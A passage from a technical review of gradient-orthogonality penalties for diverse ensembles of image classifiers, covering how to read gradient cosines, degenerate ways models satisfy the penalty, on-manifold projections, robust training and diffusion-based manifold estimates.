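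More recent designs show the same pattern. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared ResNet-50 with three newer image networks (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B). They reduced each gradient to a map of positive, negative and negligible entries, then computed the cosine between maps. The cosine was near zero for pairs of ordinary models, but consistently positive for pairs of adversarially trained models, which are trained on images altered to fool them.

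*Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) also reports negligible alignment for ordinary models and attributes it to their use of brittle patterns that mean nothing to people. If so, adversarial training may remove noise that was hiding a similarity. It may also push models towards the same features, and the cosine is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

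Cosines also vary between kinds of small network. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied networks that estimate motion in short films. The average cosine was 0.14 between networks whose wiring follows a fruit fly's visual system and −0.08 between ordinary convolutional networks of the same size, although there were only a few convolutional pairs. The higher cosine did not reliably bring more transfer. When each attack was just strong enough to fool its own target, 15% transferred between the fly networks and 29% between the convolutional ones. When attacks had a fixed strength, 61% transferred between the fly networks and 50% between the convolutional ones.

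### What to compare a reported cosine with

A cosine of 0.05 would be remarkably low for the ionosphere data but about 19 times the typical random value for an ImageNet photograph. Readers therefore need to know at least the input dimension D and whether the figure is an average of cosines or of squared cosines. For independent random directions, positive and negative cosines tend to cancel, so their average over m images has a typical size of 1/√(mD). For 100 ImageNet photographs, this is about 0.00026, so even the lowest cosine in Liu and colleagues' table, 0.01, is far above the chance level. Squared cosines don't cancel, so their average stays near 1/D regardless of the number of images.

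Averaging can also hide a strong relation, because positive and negative cosines cancel. In the red-pixel example, with equal numbers of red and yellow corners, the two rules' gradients have an average cosine of 0 but an average squared cosine of 0.5.

D itself can be misleading if the gradients do not spread evenly over the input space. Suppose every gradient lies within the quarter of a collage that holds the digit. Random directions confined to that quarter have a mean squared cosine of 4/D, so the typical cosine is twice the usual value. More generally, let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the average squared lengths of the gradients along a set of perpendicular axes, chosen so that the components along them are uncorrelated. If the gradients are otherwise random with an average of zero, the mean squared cosine is about one over the effective dimension,

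D_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

When all the λs are equal, the effective dimension is D. But suppose half of the gradient's squared length is spread evenly over 30 of the 3,072 directions for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the other half is spread evenly over the rest. The effective dimension is then about 119, and the typical cosine is 0.09 instead of 0.018. Two unrelated models could reach that value merely because their gradients are concentrated on the same broad patches of colour.

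The cosine between one model's gradient at one photograph and a second model's gradient at a different photograph gives a rough measure of this effect. It reflects general patterns, such as larger gradients near the centre, but not similarity specific to a particular image. Simply subtracting it from the original cosine can hide real similarity, however. Two identical linear models have the same gradient at every image, so their cosine is 1 even at mismatched images, and the subtraction would give 0.

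It also helps to compare a model's gradient at an image with its gradient at a slightly noisy copy. If the cosine between them is only 0.1, a cosine of 0.1 with a second model's gradient is no evidence that the two models differ. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies would make the comparison steadier. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* proves that such averaging makes gradient maps more stable when the training data change, but also less faithful to the original gradient.

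The most useful way to judge a penalty is to compare the models with others of the same design trained on the same data without it. Lowering the average squared cosine from 0.9 to 0 on tabular data is a large change in the models' gradients. If the squared cosine was already 0.001 without the penalty, there was almost nothing to reduce. The same penalty weight also has a much weaker effect in that range, because the derivative of c² is 2c, which is 0.06 at a cosine of 0.03 and 1.9 at a cosine of 0.95.

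## Ways to satisfy the penalty without using different features

When gradients are not already close to orthogonal, as with small networks or tabular data, training has to reduce the cosine between them. It can do so in at least four ways without changing which features the models use.

### Directions in which the data never vary

Suppose that x₂ is zero in every training and test image, like a corner pixel that is black in every handwritten digit. Let

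f = x₁ + x₂

g = x₁ − x₂

The gradients of f and g are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty is zero. But f and g both output x₁ on every image that occurs, and they would differ only on an image where the corner pixel was lit.

Ross and colleagues call such inputs "slack" features in their 2018 paper. They saw the problem in convolutional networks trained with the penalty on MNIST digits, where very large gradients on pixels that never change made the models' gradients orthogonal. This works because the part that the models share becomes a small fraction of each gradient. If two models' gradients are (1, a, 0) and (1, 0, a), their cosine is 1/(1 + a²), which is 0.1 when a = 3 and about 0.01 when a = 10.

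In a linear model, the prediction loss never changes the weight on x₂, because its gradient with respect to that weight is proportional to x₂, which is always zero. The penalty alone therefore determines the weight, unless some other term keeps the weights small. With K slack pixels, K + 1 models can have exactly orthogonal gradients and still all output x₁ on every real image.

### Different pixels of the same object

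Pixels that vary can still carry the same information. In a simplified image of a digit, suppose two pixels near the middle are both 1 when the digit is a one, because its stroke covers them, and both −1 when it is a zero, because they fall inside its hole. A model that uses only the first pixel has gradient (1, 0), and a model that uses only the second has gradient (0, 1). These gradients are orthogonal, but changing the digit flips both pixels and so both predictions. The models disagree only if something, such as a smudge, covers one pixel and not the other.

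Ross and colleagues warn that a group of models can "divvy up" an image by using alternate pixels. For example, an object might cover 100 pixels, labeled alternately black and white like the squares of a chessboard. Each pixel's value is the object's brightness plus independent noise, and both have a variance of 1. Model A averages the 50 black pixels and model B averages the 50 white ones. They share no pixels, so the cosine between their gradients is exactly 0. Each output has a variance of 1 + 1/50 = 1.02, and their covariance is 1, so the outputs have a correlation of 0.98 across images.

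A and B differ slightly on real images because each averages different noise. Combining them would cancel some of that noise, so an ensemble can improve even though no member has learned a new feature. Teney and colleagues point out that a feature extractor trained along with the models could copy one feature onto several channels, which would also let the models satisfy the penalty without using different features.

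### The same function added to every class score

A network that chooses among several classes usually computes a score fᵢ for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function q(x) to every class score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(q(x)), so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each score changes by ∇q, and q can be any function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single class score is meaningless on its own.

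For example, take a bird classifier that uses only the shape, with a score of x₁ for "bird" and −x₁ for "other". Make a copy by adding q = x₂ − |x₁| to both scores. The higher of the copy's two scores is then always x₂, with gradient (0, 1). The higher of the original's scores is |x₁|, with gradient (1, 0) or (−1, 0). A penalty on the gradient of the highest score would therefore be zero, and anyone who looked at the gradients would take the copy for a sky model. Its probabilities are those of the shape model:

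| Input | Original scores (bird, other) | Copy's scores (bird, other) | Probability of "bird" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in the sky (1, 1) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 88% |
| Bird in the street (1, −1) | 1, −1 | −1, −3 | 88% |
| Other object (−1, −1) | −1, 1 | −3, −1 | 12% |

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the same thing on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heatmaps based on the scores kept highlighting the upper left corner of the image, while heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two models can be equivalent near an input but have very different score gradients.

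These constructions are deliberate, and most of the published penalties prevent them. Ross and colleagues take the gradient of the log-odds, which is the difference between two scores, so q cancels. It also cancels in the loss gradients that Kariyappa and Qureshi use. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues penalise the gradient of the highest class score, but their classifiers for the collages and for images in different visual styles used a sigmoid. A sigmoid turns each score into a probability separately, so adding q would have changed the predictions. The problem mainly affects people who apply the penalty to the raw scores of a softmax classifier.

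### Shorter gradients

A penalty on the dot product also falls if the gradients get shorter without changing direction. Two copies of the model 3x₁ have gradients of length 3 and a dot product of 9. Suppose both are replaced with 3·tanh(3x₁), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At the training points, where x₁ is 1 or −1, the outputs barely change, from ±3 to ±2.99. But the curve is nearly flat there, so the gradients' length falls to 0.089 and their dot product to 0.008. The two models are still identical, and the cosine between their gradients is still 1.

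Very short gradients can lower even the squared cosine penalty, because Ross and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to its denominator in the 2018 paper to avoid dividing by zero. If two parallel gradients each have a length of 0.01, the penalty is 10⁻⁸/(10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶), or about 0.01 instead of 1.

Teney and colleagues tested how much of their method's benefit came from shorter gradients by comparing it with a penalty on the squared gradient length alone. The table gives the collage average described earlier and the accuracy of the best of 64 models on activity photographs and on paintings. It also gives the AUC (as a percentage) on a separate set of photographs for the model that did best on the paintings.

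| Test | No penalty | Gradient length only | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collages, 32 models | 62.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 |
| Activity photographs | 64.9 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| Paintings | 85.7 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Separate photographs | 74.6 | 74.1 | 79.7 |

Shorter gradients explain none of the gain on the collages, but they could explain nearly all of the gain on the activity photographs. The gain on the photographs is therefore little evidence that misaligned gradients led the models to different features.

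### What training finds on the collages

Three of the four tiles in each collage offer an alternative to the digit, so the collages show whether training satisfies the penalty in these ways even when other features are available. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues tested the penalty without any further constraint. The average accuracies given earlier hide large differences between tiles. Each figure below is the accuracy of the best model on that tile. The clothing figures for eight models are calculated from the averages.

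| Models and penalty | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, none | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% |
| 8, squared cosine | 99.7% | 50.4% | about 52% | 50.2% |
| 8, dot product | 99.5% | 53.5% | about 53% | 50.5% |
| 1,024, squared cosine | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| 128, dot product | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Upper bound | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

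With eight models, the penalty had almost no effect on which tiles the models could use. Randomly hiding input pixels did about as well, with an average of 64.1%. Gradient maps showed that each penalised model relied on one or a few pixels. Teney and colleagues describe these solutions as trivial and similar to adversarial examples.

The number of pixels helps explain why so many models were needed. The networks saw collages of 16 by 16 pixels, so the digit's tile had 64 pixels. If each model uses a different pixel, up to 64 models can have exactly orthogonal gradients without using another tile. The real limit is probably lower, because some of those pixels carry little information about the digit. Eight models fit easily within the tile, but with 128 or 1,024, some must use another tile or have a higher penalty.

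This cannot be the whole explanation, because eight models with the dot product did much better in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. In the later experiments, Teney and colleagues used smaller networks and prepared the images differently, smoothing them while shrinking them, evening out the contrast, and replacing nearly black pixels with faint noise. Any of these changes could have made it harder for models to stop relying on the digit. The noise also meant the dark pixels around the digit were no longer strictly constant, but it was so faint that a model could still have put a fairly large gradient on them without losing much accuracy.

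In the tests on the collages, models trained one after another all kept relying on the digit. Teney and colleagues report that this happened whether they applied the penalty to the last two models or to all the models so far. They attribute this to each new model needing to differ only marginally from the one before. They also report that researchers who had used a similar method told them privately that "sequential training doesn't work in most cases".

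Simplicity bias would produce this result. Once the first model is fixed, the easiest rule to learn with an orthogonal gradient is to read the same digit from a neighbouring pixel. When all the models train together, the penalty pushes their gradients apart before any model has learned to rely on the digit, which may be why some learn to use other tiles.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

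Sometimes two models really do use different information, but the difference is not one that a person could name. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain many patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if

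E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Suppose every bird photograph contains a bird shape with a strength of 10 and static with a strength of 0.1, and both strengths are negative in photographs of other objects. Either feature is enough to classify every photograph. An attack of length 0.5 can reduce the shape's strength to 9.5, which doesn't change the classification, but it can reduce the static's strength from 0.1 to −0.4, which does. If the two patterns are orthogonal, a model that uses the shape and a model that uses the static have orthogonal gradients. The models use different features by any statistical standard, but no change to a property that people can name would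 affect only the second model.

To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered the images in the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. For each image, they chose a new class, for example at random.
2. They changed the image very slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to the new class.
3. They labelled it with the new class. To a person, a picture of a dog now seemed to have the wrong label.
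4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network classified the ordinary photographs well. The new classes were chosen at random, so an image's visible content was almost unrelated to its new label, and the network must have learned from the faint changes. These changes therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural images and predict their real classes. Some adversarial examples lack such patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran that constructs them.

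*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why attacks transfer. A penalty could reduce transfer by making models share fewer of these features, while every model still relied on the same visible shape.

Later work disputes how separate these patterns are from what people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that are independent of robust features, such as dataset artefacts, from patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with robust features. The second kind may be easier to interpret than it appears. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images and, for most images, did much better than chance. *Adversarial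 Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects the theory in its title, but still describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans. Whichever account is right, a model that classifies natural images accurately may still be using features that people have no name for.

### Whether gradients mark the features a model uses

Teney and colleagues justify the penalty on the premise that gradients indicate which features a model uses. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* tests a version of this premise, that inputs with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. It ranks the pixels of each image by gradient size and creates two datasets, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked. It then trains new networks on each dataset. If the premise is right, the first dataset should give higher accuracy.

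The gradients of adversarially trained networks consistently passed this test. Those of ordinary networks passed in some cases, such as small fully connected networks trained on images of house numbers, but could also fail badly. One reason is the effect already described for images made of blocks, where an image's gradient also marks blocks that hold the pattern only in other images. In an experiment with a digit in one half of each image and a meaningless square in the other, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

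Part of the dot product in the orthogonality penalty can come from places where an image contains nothing relevant. Suppose an image has a digit in one half and a square in the other, and let the first entry of each gradient stand for the digit's half and the second for the square's half. If two models have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) at this image, the penalty is zero even though both models respond to the digit in the same way.

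Srinivas and Fleuret similarly point out that the gradients of a network's class scores could be almost anything without changing its predictions, and they ask why those of real networks usually look sensible. They suggest that a class score partly measures how typical an image is of that class, which differs from what distinguishes the class from others. To test this, they trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. They strengthened the network's hidden model of typical images in some and weakened it in one. They then set the pixels that had the smallest gradients to a uniform value and measured how well the networks still classified the images.

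Strengthening the hidden model made the gradients better at finding unimportant pixels. They were even better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels that network could do without. So two models' score gradients may differ because the models represent typical images differently, not because they use different features to decide.

### The argument from maximal sets

Teney and colleagues conceded to their reviewer that the penalty does not guarantee semantic disentanglement, but they argue that the members of a large enough set of models "cannot be decomposed" into simpler, locally independent functions. If this were true, it would rule out mixtures such as A and B, which combine the shape with the sky.

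The argument relies on a 2018 definition by Ross and colleagues. A set of accurate, locally independent models is complete if no other accurate model is locally independent of them all. A maximal set is a complete set of the largest possible size. Ross and colleagues claim that the members of such a set cannot be broken down further, but they support the claim with experiments on synthetic data and leave the theory for future work. "Guaranteed" is therefore too strong, and the toy bird classifiers are a counterexample.

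Mixtures A (3x₁ + 4x₂) and B (4x₁ − 3x₂) are accurate and locally independent. Two inputs allow at most two such models, so A and B form a maximal set. But A is plainly a combination of x₁ and x₂, which are accurate and locally independent themselves. The decomposition works in the other direction too, since

x₁ = (3A + 4B)/25

Shape and sky are also a maximal set, and each member of either set splits into the members of the other. The definition includes no preference for models that use a single input, so it gives no reason to call x₁ simpler. The models x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from the first escape are also a maximal set, even though they give identical answers on every input that occurs.

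A large enough set of models will include at least one that responds to the desired feature, though perhaps only slightly and along with many other things. If D models have orthogonal gradients in a space of D inputs, the squared cosines between those gradients and any chosen direction add up to 1. At least one model's gradient must therefore have a cosine of 1/√D or more, in absolute value, with the direction of the desired feature. This minimum is 0.71 for two inputs, but only 0.06 for the 256 pixels of a shrunken collage.

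Adding more models also doesn't always bring the set closer to named features. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues acknowledge that with too few models, one model may combine several features, while with too many, each may learn only part of a good solution. For images, Ross and colleagues suggest that getting one model to respond to the object and others to its surroundings may be possible in practice only if the models work from a learned representation instead of pixels.

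## Restricting gradients to directions in which data vary

The penalty treats every direction in input space alike, including directions in which natural images hardly vary. This is why slack pixels and alternate pixels let two copies of one rule have orthogonal gradients. An obvious remedy is to compare only the parts of the gradients that lie along the data manifold. This would support the third claim in the chain, that models with orthogonal gradients respond differently on natural data. It would not necessarily support the fourth, that they differ in nameable content.

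### Projecting gradients onto the manifold

A small enough patch of a curved sheet looks flat. The flat plane that touches the sheet at a point is the tangent space there, and its directions are the ones in which a natural input can change slightly and stay natural. Ross and colleagues propose this version of the penalty:

1. At an input x, collect vectors that span the tangent space and make them the columns of a matrix J(x).
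2. Take the dot product of each model's gradient with each tangent vector. This gives two short lists of numbers, ∇fᵀJ and ∇gᵀJ.
3. Penalise the squared cosine between these lists instead of the squared cosine between the full gradients.

For example, suppose every natural input has the form (u, v, u), so that x₁ and x₃ are always equal. The inputs then lie on a plane with tangent vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0).

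| Model | Gradient | Dot products with the tangent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₃ | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The ordinary penalty is 0 for all three pairs. The projected penalty is 1 for x₁ and x₃, which give the same output on every natural input, and 0 for the two pairs that include x₂.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a curved surface in three dimensions. They generated the surface with a random neural network, so they knew its tangent vectors exactly. Two models' decision boundaries across the surface differed only slightly with the ordinary penalty, but were as different as possible with the projected penalty.

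Projection also works on the chessboard example, in which one model averages an object's 50 black pixels and another averages its 50 white ones. The images vary most in the direction in which all 100 pixels brighten or darken together, with a variance of 101, compared with 1 in each of the 99 perpendicular directions. If we keep only this direction, both gradients project onto the same vector and their cosine rises from 0 to 1.

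The dimension of the manifold limits how many models can be independent in this sense. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the extreme case, where the manifold is a single line. Two linear classifiers with orthogonal weights can split this line at the same point and so make identical decisions on all natural data.

### The on-manifold loss

Real images do not come with tangent vectors, so one has to estimate the manifold from unlabelled examples. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues estimate it in two ways.

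Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. Projecting a gradient onto the first few directions keeps its components along them and drops the rest. PCA uses the same directions at every image, so it can represent only a flat manifold.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, with some noise added to the numbers during training. It can represent a curved manifold. Teney and colleagues project a gradient by passing it through linearised versions of the autoencoder's layers, which in effect calculates how the reconstruction would move if the image moved along the gradient. If the trained autoencoder discards a change, such as a small change to one pixel, its projection is close to zero.

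They then add a loss that penalises the distance between each gradient and its projection:

L_manifold = ‖proj(x, ∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖²

This loss heavily penalizes the slack-pixel trick. In the earlier example with gradients (1, a, 0) and (1, 0, a), each model has a loss of a². Reducing the cosine to 0.1 therefore gives each model a loss of 9, and reducing it to about 0.01 gives each a loss of 100.

The orthogonality penalty still compares the full gradients, so the method works only to the extent that the gradients stay close to the manifold. Let ρ be the share of each gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If the full gradients are orthogonal, the dot product of their on-manifold parts must cancel that of their off-manifold parts. The cosine between the on-manifold parts is therefore at most

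ρ / (1 − ρ)

in absolute value. This is 0.11 when ρ is 0.1, but it reaches 1 when ρ is 0.5, and orthogonality then guarantees nothing about natural data. The models x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, where x₂ never varies, are exactly this case.

Ross and colleagues' version avoids the problem by applying the penalty directly to the projected gradients. Teney and colleagues tried this hard projection first and report that it failed with multilayer networks because the independence objective was too hard to optimise under such a strict constraint. It worked with linear classifiers, perhaps because their gradients are the same for every image. They found that the softer loss was easy to train and worked even when the model of the manifold was imperfect.

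### Results on the collages

The collages are shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, so each has 256 pixels. Teney and colleagues estimated from the distances between neighbouring images that the data have only about 24 dimensions. To restrict the gradients to these dimensions, they used either 24 principal components, which capture about 85% of the variance, or an autoencoder that compresses each image into 24 numbers. The table shows the accuracy of the best of eight models on each tile.

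| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses, PCA | 97.3% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 72.3% |
| Both losses, autoencoder | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| Autoencoder, then fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Upper bound | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

Eight models trained with the orthogonality penalty alone averaged only 63.0% accuracy. Shorter gradients would also reduce the on-manifold loss, but a penalty on gradient length alone averaged 63.8%, so shorter gradients are unlikely to explain the improvement. Without the orthogonality penalty, the on-manifold loss smooths the gradients but leaves accuracy almost the same as with ordinary training.

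Gradient maps show why the combination helps. With the on-manifold loss, each model responds to a whole region of the image instead of a few pixels. The networks are fully connected and have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, so this preference comes from the data, in which neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Teney and colleagues tested the best model for each tile on the other three and found that the models had specialised in different tiles, so the combination succeeds by the intervention test.

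The fine-tuning step turns off both penalties and, in each image, shows each pixel only to the model with the largest gradient there. The other models receive a random value from another image instead. This raises accuracy on the clothing by 20 percentage points. Retraining the models from scratch on the masked images works about as well, so the penalised gradients help mainly by dividing up the pixels. This suits the collages because each tile has its own pixels, but a mask could not give a digit's colour to one model and its shape to another.

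Four models are enough to learn all four tiles, and groups of up to 24 also do well. Accuracy declines in larger groups, which Teney and colleagues note matches the estimated dimension of the data. The decline is only weak evidence for that estimate, because they also built their PCA and autoencoder with 24 dimensions. Gradients that lie exactly within such a model of the manifold can have at most 24 orthogonal directions, whatever the data's true dimension.

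### Where the information about the tiles came from

Teney and colleagues learned the manifold from the training and test images together. The unlabelled images therefore included the test sets' mismatched tiles, which showed that the tiles can change independently.

In the toy bird data, all the training examples sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so PCA finds a single direction of variation, along which shape and sky change together. The shape model's gradient, (2, 0), projects to (1, 1), and the sky model's, (0, 3), projects to (1.5, 1.5). The cosine between the projections is 1, so a penalty on the projected gradients would be the same as if the two models were identical. The on-manifold loss would be 2 for the shape model, 4.5 for the sky model and zero for the blend x₁ + x₂, so it would push training away from both of the models we want.

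If we add unlabelled photographs of birds in the street and other objects against the sky, the data vary in both directions. Every gradient then lies on the manifold, and the shape and sky models count as independent again. Even without labels, the new photographs show that shape and sky can vary separately.

The collages are a less extreme case, because two training collages of the same class can contain differently drawn zeros or different cars, so the training images alone show some variation within each tile. Still, the improvement from 63.0% to 76.2% combines the effect of a better constraint with the effect of extra data. Learning the manifold from only the training images would show how much the test images contributed. The disagreement methods D-BAT and DivDis need similar data, and Teney and colleagues say that the unlabelled examples should ideally include the kind of OOD data expected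 at test time.

### Orthogonal and on the manifold, but not semantic

The on-manifold constraint ensures less than some researchers have claimed. Teney and colleagues write that it ensures that the models' features remain "semantically meaningful", and Mucsányi and colleagues write that it ensures that the next model will look at a "*meaningful* new cue".

Mixtures A and B are a counterexample. Once the unlabelled data include birds in the street, the toy manifold is the whole plane. Their gradients, (3, 4) and (4, −3), lie in this plane and are orthogonal, so both losses are zero, even though each model uses both the shape and the sky.

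Several manifold directions can also belong to one object. A handwritten zero can become wider, more slanted or thicker, and each of these natural changes has its own direction. The collage results include a larger-scale example. If 24 models each use just one of the four tiles, at least six of them must share a tile. Teney and colleagues observed that larger groups learn finer-grained features. The models in such a group differ on natural images, but many will use the same tile.

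Two models can even make their gradients orthogonal by using variation unrelated to the label. Let x₁ be the shape, equal to 1 for birds and −1 for other objects, and let x₃ be the graininess of the photograph, which varies between −0.5 and 0.5 regardless of the object. The models x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃ have orthogonal gradients, and both gradients lie on the manifold. But x₃ is never large enough to change the sign of the output, so both models always give the same answer as shape alone. This is an on-manifold version of the slack-pixel trick. Training favors it less than the original trick, because graininess makes each model's confidence vary, but the resulting increase in loss may be small compared with the orthogonality penalty it avoids.

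A poor model of the manifold creates further errors. PCA ranks directions by how much the pixels vary along them, which may have little to do with their importance for the task. A small lesion in a medical scan changes few pixels and could fall within the discarded 15% of the variance. The loss would then discourage every model from using it. Keeping more components avoids this, but keeping all of them removes the constraint, because every gradient then counts as on-manifold.

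The result also depends on the choice of tangent vectors. In the earlier example, x₁ was shape plus sky and x₂ was sky alone, so the pure shape and sky models had gradients (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are not orthogonal. Changing only the shape moves the input along (1, 0), while changing only the sky moves it along (1, 1). With these two vectors in J, the dot products are (1, 0) for the shape model and (0, 1) for the sky model, so the cosine is 0. Ross and colleagues' formula would therefore classify the pure models as independent if someone supplied a tangent vector for each named property, but PCA and autoencoders do not label their vectors by property. Even with the right vectors, a zero cosine would not rule out models that mix the two properties, and anyone who knew the vectors could run an intervention test instead.

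### Repelling gradients along the main components

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, use the data's principal components differently. They scale each model's gradient to length 1, express it along the components, and measure the similarity of two such gradients s and t as

exp(−(1/2h) · Σ λᵢ(sᵢ − tᵢ)²)

where λᵢ is the variance of the data along component i, and h is a scale that adapts during training. Training pushes the models apart by reducing this similarity. A difference along a component with variance 100 counts a hundred times as much as an equal difference along one with variance 1, so the models gain most by differing where the data vary most. The method does not aim for a right angle. If all the λs are 1, the sum is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the similarity is lowest when the gradients are opposed.

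The table shows the accuracy of ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and on images degraded by 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise.

| Ensemble | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained | 96.3% | 78.1% |
| Squared-cosine penalty of Ross and colleagues | 96.4% | 78.2% |
| Repulsion, all directions equal | 96.3% | 78.0% |
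| Repulsion, scaled by the data's variance | 96.1% | 80.5% |

Only the scaled repulsion improved accuracy on corrupted images. The unscaled repulsion and the squared-cosine penalty made practically no difference. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the scaled repulsion reached 32.2% on corrupted images, compared with 31.8% for independently trained networks and 31.2% with the squared-cosine penalty.

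Trinh and colleagues expect their method to make each network learn different features. The results are at least as consistent with a simpler explanation they also give, that the scaling makes every network depend less on low-variance directions, which corruptions tend to disturb. To separate the two effects, they compared their method with ordinary ensembles whose first layer was initialised and regularised to favour high-variance directions, without any repulsion. This change raised the ordinary ensembles' accuracy on corrupted images from 78.1% to 78.7%. They attribute the remaining gap between these ensembles and their method to different networks learning complementary patterns. That may be right, but they measured accuracy, calibration and uncertainty, and did not test which named properties each network used. Their method also takes about three times as long to train as an ordinary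 ensemble.

### Robust training and perceptually aligned gradients

Another way to keep gradients near the manifold is to make each network robust to small changes in its input. Robust image classifiers often have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning gradients that resemble the objects in the picture. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains this alignment with the same quantity ρ, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length.

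If a little random noise of variance σ² is added to each input value, the average squared change in the output is, to first order, σ²‖∇f‖². The off-manifold part of the noise alone gives σ²‖∇f_off‖², and the ratio of the two is ρ. So for small noise, a model's gradients lie close to the manifold exactly when it responds little to the off-manifold part of the noise compared with the whole.

Common robustness methods do not distinguish between on-manifold and off-manifold directions, so it is not obvious why they should reduce ρ. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a penalty on the squared gradient length is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Shrinking the on-manifold part makes it harder to fit the labels, whereas shrinking the off-manifold part costs nothing. They measured both kinds of sensitivity in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate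 the tangent space:

- Without much robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise.
- With more, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. The gradients looked most natural in this middle range.
- With too much, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

They also distinguish the data manifold from what they call the signal manifold, which leaves out variation unrelated to the label, such as the graininess in the example above. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie on the signal manifold. In an experiment on digit images with a distracting letter "A" added, noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, affected an adversarially trained network much less than an ordinary one. Robust training might therefore discourage the graininess trick as well as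 the slack-pixel trick.

This restriction does not help separate features that all predict the label. If every training bird appears against the sky, the sky is part of the signal. Robust training may even work against the orthogonality penalty in this case. Srinivas and colleagues note that in a linear model with a squared loss, penalizing the size of the weights makes them a combination of the training inputs. Every toy training input is a multiple of (1, 1), so every such model is a multiple of x₁ + x₂. These models all use shape and sky equally, and no two are orthogonal. This fits the consistently positive cosines between the input gradients of adversarially trained image networks.

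### Diffusion models as models of the manifold

Teney and colleagues suggested in 2022 that newer generative models, including diffusion models, could provide better projections. Later work has developed the necessary tools, mostly for other purposes such as image editing. When a diffusion model removes a little noise from an image, it moves the image back towards the manifold. *Landing with the Score* (2025) proves that, as the noise level approaches zero, an ideal denoiser approximates the map from each point to the closest point on the manifold. The derivative of that map approximates the projection onto the tangent space, which the on-manifold loss requires.

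Other methods extract the tangent directions themselves. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) does this for a diffusion model, which has no small set of latent numbers like an autoencoder's. It uses the derivatives of the model's score (the direction in which an image becomes more probable) to separate tangent directions from those that leave the manifold. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) examines how small changes in the generator's starting noise move the finished image. The directions in which the image barely moves lead off the manifold, and the rest approximately span the tangent space. *GeoEdit* (2026) avoids these derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks. It generates slightly different versions of an image and applies PCA to them, which keeps the simplicity of PCA without assuming that the whole manifold is flat.

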